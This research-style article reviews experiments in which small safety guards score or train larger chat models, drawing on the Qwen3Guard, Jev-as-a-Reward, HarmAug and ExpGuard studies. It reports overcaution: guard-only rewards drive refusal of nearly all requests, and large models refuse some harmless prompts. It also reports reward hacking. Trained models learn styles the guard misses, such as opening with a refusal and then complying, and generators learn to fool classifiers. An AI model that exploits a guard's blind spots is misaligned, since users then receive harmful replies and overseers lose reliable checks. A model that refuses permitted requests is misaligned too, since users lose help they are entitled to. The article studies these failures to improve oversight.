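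If the gap between labeler and ceiling were ten points and each score had a standard error of one point, a PGR of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to distinguish a substantial recovery from none. Comparing the larger students with the same-size one requires more gold labels, because their gains may differ by only a few points.

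## Using a distilled guard to train or check a larger chat model

Few researchers have trained a larger classifier on a small guard's labels, but developers already use guards to supervise chat models. The guard scores the chat model's replies, and developers use the scores as a training reward or to choose which replies enter the training data. This resembles weak supervision because the guard can be much smaller than the chat model, but in the published cases the two differ little in strength.

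### Rewards instead of labels

In the classification experiments, a weak model labels a fixed set of texts once. With a reward, the chat model writes the texts itself, in a loop called reinforcement learning:

1. The chat model writes several replies to a prompt.
2. The guard scores each reply, for example with one minus its probability of harm.
3. The training algorithm makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
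4. The slightly changed chat model writes new replies, and the guard scores those.

Data selection is a shorter method, in which the guard scores a batch of replies and the developer fine-tunes the chat model on the best-scoring ones.

An error that a guard makes rarely on a fixed set of texts can become common when the guard is used to train a chat model, because the chat model learns to write whatever the guard scores well. Suppose 400 of 1,000 replies to harmful requests are harmful, and the guard catches all but 4, which have an unusual style. Training removes the 396 that it catches. If only the other 4 remain, the number of harmful replies has fallen by 99%. If the model instead learns the unusual style and uses it in 200 harmful replies, the number has fallen by only half. The guard flags nothing in either case, so its scores cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

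The guard's false alarms can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If the guard flags harmless replies about medicines, the chat model learns to avoid the subject, often by refusing.

The chat model's own knowledge of harm also offers less protection against the guard's errors. Such knowledge may keep a student classifier from learning some of its labeler's errors, but a chat model may represent a reply as harmful and still learn to write it, because the reward depends only on the guard's score.

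Calculating PGR here would also require a ceiling, the same chat model trained with correct judgments as its reward. People could hardly supply those judgments, since a single run can require tens of thousands of scores. None of the published cases includes such a ceiling.

### Qwen3Guard as the reward

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using a guard with 4 billion parameters to train Qwen3-4B, a chat model of the same size. The training prompts were all harmful requests, some disguised, from the public dataset WildJailbreak. The team kept only prompts for which eight sample replies included both safe and unsafe ones, so that the safe replies would receive different rewards from the unsafe ones.

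The team compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 for replies the guard rated safe and 0 for those it rated controversial or unsafe. The hybrid reward was a helpfulness score from another model, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe replies. When the chat model wrote out its reasoning before replying, the guard checked the reasoning too.

The table gives percentages. Two other models judged safety, and one of them, WildGuard, also counted refusals. Arena-Hard is a test of general helpfulness.

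| Mode | Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | None (original model) | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| No reasoning | Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| No reasoning | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Reasoning | None (original model) | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Reasoning | Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
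| Reasoning | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

With the guard-only reward, the chat model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. The hybrid reward prevented this excessive refusal and kept most of the safety gain, but it lowered the reasoning version's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9 to 51.2.

The low refusal rates are limited evidence about over-refusal, because the report does not specify whether they cover the 2,000 harmful test prompts, the 210 harmless ones, or both. A single run on 210 prompts could not produce a rate of 5.3%, so the figure probably includes harmful prompts. Training also penalized refusals of harmful requests, which taught the model to give safe answers to them instead.

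The two safety judges give different estimates of how much harm remains. Without reasoning, the hybrid reward cut the share of replies that WildGuard labels unsafe by 95%, from 35.3% to 1.9%. The share that Qwen3-235B labels unsafe fell by 74%, from 52.5% to 13.5%. Training may have removed mainly the harm that small guards detect, although the larger judge may just be stricter. The larger judge also isn't fully independent, since another version of it helped label the guard's training data.

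Those labels also make this a poor example of weak supervision. The guard was as large as the chat model and had learned from far larger models. Using its scores as a reward trained the chat model on the larger models' judgments, which is closer to distillation in two steps.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also builds a reward from Qwen3Guard's verdicts. A reply can receive up to 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts but only 0.5 on sensitive ones, where compliance earns a separate reward. The aim is again to stop the model from refusing too much. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that training models to reason about a user's intent only partly fixes over-refusal.

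Over-refusal also persists in much larger models. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters whose safety training included reinforcement learning. The model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

### A 7-billion-parameter guard and an 8-billion-parameter chat model

The closest published case to a smaller guard training a larger chat model is in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, by Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026). They used WildGuard, which was itself distilled mostly from GPT-4, to train Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained the same chat model with Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of a label.

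Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight replies to each of 32 prompts per step, or 76,800 replies in all. The reward was one minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts and one minus the probability of a refusal on other prompts. Other versions turned Jev's harm probability into a yes-or-no reward or added a helpfulness score.

The table gives the results of two runs for each reward. HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure compliance with harmful requests, each with its own grader. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. The last column is the win rate against the original model on general helpfulness.

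| Reward | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.287 | 0.018 | 0.287 | 0.5 |
| WildGuard | 0.040 / 0.063 | 0.046 / 0.031 | 0.591 / 0.196 | 0.403 / 0.452 |
| Jev, probability | 0.040 / 0.153 | 0.009 / 0.013 | 0.256 / 0.157 | 0.227 / 0.341 |
| Jev, yes or no | 0.163 / 0.167 | 0.021 / 0.022 | 0.090 / 0.240 | 0.275 / 0.339 |
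| Jev, probability and helpfulness | 0.017 / 0.033 | 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.428 / 0.229 | 0.594 / 0.532 |

WildGuard's reward cut compliance on HarmBench by more than three quarters, but the StrongREJECT score rose in both runs. The reward's effect on over-refusal is unclear, because refusals of harmless prompts doubled in one run and fell by a third in the other.

The researchers then tracked harmful replies that the reward judge confidently passed as safe. They measured these both as a percentage of all harmful replies and as a percentage of all replies to harmful prompts. If training reduces detected harm faster than missed harm, the first percentage rises while the second falls. If the chat model learns to exploit the judge's errors, the second rises too.

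When Jev's probability was the reward, the share of replies labeled unsafe by a version of Qwen3Guard not used in the reward fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. When WildGuard's probability was the reward, Qwen3Guard's labels showed no change, but those of the other reference judge, the larger gpt-oss-120b, showed an increase in both runs. The increase was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the replies behind this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe.

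This is the best evidence so far that a chat model can learn to exploit a guard of about its own size, but it is weak. It relies on one reference judge, and nobody checked the WildGuard runs by hand. In two of the Jev runs, people reviewed replies that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, and rated only 13.3% of them harmful.

When the researchers used a yes-or-no verdict from Jev as the reward instead of its probability, the amount of harm that Jev passed rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. Under a yes-or-no reward, a reply with a harm probability of 0.49 scores the same as one with 0.01, so training does not push the model from barely acceptable replies to clearly safe ones. All eight replies to a harmful prompt also received the same reward 92% of the time, compared with 70 to 75% when the reward was the probability, and the model learns nothing from such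 groups. Compliance on HarmBench still fell, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. The guard-only reward in the Qwen experiment was also a yes-or-no verdict.

### Checking replies with a guard and a stronger judge

A developer can also use a guard only to check replies and send low-confidence cases to a stronger judge. This saves money, but harmful replies that the guard confidently passes never reach the stronger judge. On a human-labeled test, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies (11.2%) and raised no confident false alarms. A stricter confidence threshold reduced these misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all replies then needed the stronger judge.

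A second guard helps less than it would if its errors were unrelated to the first guard's. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 replies, where unrelated errors would have produced about three shared misses, and WildGuard missed 16. More capable judges had similar trouble with replies from the end of training. Of the replies that Jev confidently passed, people had rated ten harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of those ten.

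Ten replies is a very small sample, and their labels are uncertain. The two annotators often disagreed (kappa of 0.21), and before the final decision they had not both labeled any of the ten "harmful". These replies may therefore be borderline cases rather than clear harms that every judge missed.

### HarmAug's test under optimization

Burns and colleagues listed robustness to optimization as an open problem, and asked whether a reward model trained with weak supervision would remain reliable when used in reinforcement learning. In *HarmAug*, Lee and colleagues ran a related test by training a text generator to produce prompts that draw harmful replies, using a small classifier's harm score as the reward. They repeated this with three classifiers, then used Llama Guard 3, the large guard, to score the results.

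| Small classifier used as reward | Reward in training | Large guard's score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmAug's distilled student | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-R4 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| HateBERT | 0.84 | 0.00 |

The three training rewards were nearly identical, so they could not show that two of the generators had learned only to fool their classifier. A fixed test could give some indication, depending on the benchmark. On OpenAI Moderation, HateBERT's F1 was 0.64, only 0.08 below the distilled student's, which hardly suggests a collapse to zero. On HarmBench, HateBERT scored 0.14 and RoBERTa-R4 0.03, so a developer who ran that test would have rejected both.

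Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore necessary but may not be enough. The experiment cannot show whether it is, because no classifier did well on all the fixed tests and then failed under optimization. Repeating the experiment with the student trained without synthetic data would help, because its average F1 was almost the same as the published student's. If the large guard scored that student's generator much lower than the published student's, fixed tests would be a poor guide to performance under optimization.

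Three features of the experiment also make its result look better than it might be in practice. The judge was a guard model and the student's teacher, so a harmless prompt that teacher and student both wrongly flag counts as a success. The generator had 124 million parameters, fewer than the student's 435 million, and a stronger generator might find more errors. The generator searched for text that the classifier scores as harmful, so it could exploit only false alarms. The experiment did not test missed harms, which are what a chat model exploits in safety training.

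### Cases the supervisor cannot judge

Weak-to-strong research mainly concerns tasks that the supervisor cannot judge correctly. Much of moderation is easy by comparison, but specialist fields contain harder cases. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. A guard that hasn't learned this meaning may allow a request for ways to hide a haircut from investors.

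In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a 7-billion-parameter guard for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts based on them, and used three other language models to label the results. Their test has 2,275 items. The table gives F1 in percent, first for prompts and then for replies.

| Guard | Finance | Medicine | Law | All |
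|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 / 87.6 | 69.1 / 81.9 | 67.5 / 80.4 | 71.1 / 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 / 82.4 | 81.0 / 62.8 | 88.0 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 / 96.7 | 91.2 / 86.2 | 94.6 / 92.4 | 93.3 / 92.7 |
| ExpGuard without specialist data | – | – | – | 85.3 / 92.0 |

General guards miss a lot here, but the last row suggests that a lack of specialist knowledge is only part of the reason. Without specialist training data, ExpGuard's score on prompts falls by 8 points, to about WildGuard's level. Its score on replies falls by less than a point and remains almost 15 points above WildGuard's. Some of the gain that specialist data brings on prompts may also come from style, because the same procedure produced both that data and the test.

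Policy also explains some of the low scores. In the full dataset, 76% of the harmful finance items are about fraud, scams or deception. OpenAI's Moderation API scores below 1% on the test's prompts and replies, probably more because of which harms it covers than how well it understands finance.

The test is also unlikely to contain cases that language models cannot judge. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of the three labeling models chose exactly the same category, which removed the most ambiguous items. Experts checked only the finance items and agreed closely with the models (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies), but they were reviewing existing labels, which can encourage agreement.

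Some items are hard because of policy questions rather than missing knowledge. One example is a prompt about how to perform Durkan's test, a simple wrist examination for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the models classified it as unqualified professional advice, which counts as harmful, and the third classified it as harmless. All three identified the test correctly, so more expertise would not resolve their disagreement, though it would help with the "haircut" example.

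The useful cases for a weak-to-strong experiment are those where a specialist can establish the right answer and the guard cannot. A guard without specialist training could label finance prompts for a larger model, and bankers could supply the gold labels. The 8-point difference on prompts suggests the gap might be wide enough to measure.

### Two differences from supervising superhuman models

Burns and colleagues identified two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the problem they stand for. Both apply to guards.

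"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the first difference imitation saliency. A future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If people supervise it, it may learn to reproduce their judgments instead of using its better ones. Today's large models haven't had comparable training in predicting a small model's errors, so those errors may be harder for them to copy.

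This difference is probably clear in harm labels. Pretraining text contains many moderation decisions and complaints about them, so a large model may already represent what a typical moderator would flag. That text contains far fewer examples of any particular guard's mistakes. A student that overrules a guard might therefore still copy a human moderator. This matters less for simple errors, which are easy to copy from either supervisor.

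An experimenter could test this by training the same student model once on a guard's labels and once on labels from non-specialists with the same error rate, then comparing how many of the labeling errors it copies each time. Burns and colleagues propose a similar check in which third-grade children supervise a strong model.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. Models in current experiments have read many human answers to the same or similar tasks, so weak labels may only need to point them to something they have already seen. Human text would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, so that knowledge might be harder to elicit.

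Leakage could be especially strong for harm, because pretraining text includes laws, news reports, platform rules and forum arguments that describe what people consider harmful and why. A weak guard's labels may therefore bring out good harm judgments unusually easily, and success would be weak evidence that such labels can bring out knowledge no person has written down. But familiar subject matter evidently does not make every judgment easy to elicit. The 2023 experiment recovered little of the performance gap on reward modeling, although pretraining text is also full of opinions about good answers.

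Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If a large model judged harm well from a short prompt, without any labels, that would be a sign of leakage. They also ran an image experiment to show that elicitation can work without it. They used labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier, to train models that had been pretrained on unlabeled images, and these models clearly outperformed AlexNet. No comparable test exists for harm, and one would be difficult to design because removing every human opinion about harm from the pretraining text would also remove much of the language.

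### Studying guards because developers use them

One reply to both objections is that guards supervise chat models today, so their failures matter regardless of what we can learn from them about superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues defend their own setup in a similar way, arguing that better ways of learning from weak supervision would make current models easier to align.

This is a good reason to study guards as rewards, but it requires different measurements. A developer needs to know how much harm the trained chat model still produces and how many harmless requests it refuses, and PGR measures neither. The most useful check is for people to read replies from late in training, including ones the guard confidently passed, because the guard's remaining errors will be there. Lee, Moon and colleagues did this for Jev with 200 replies, few enough for most developers to repeat the check whenever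 they change the guard.
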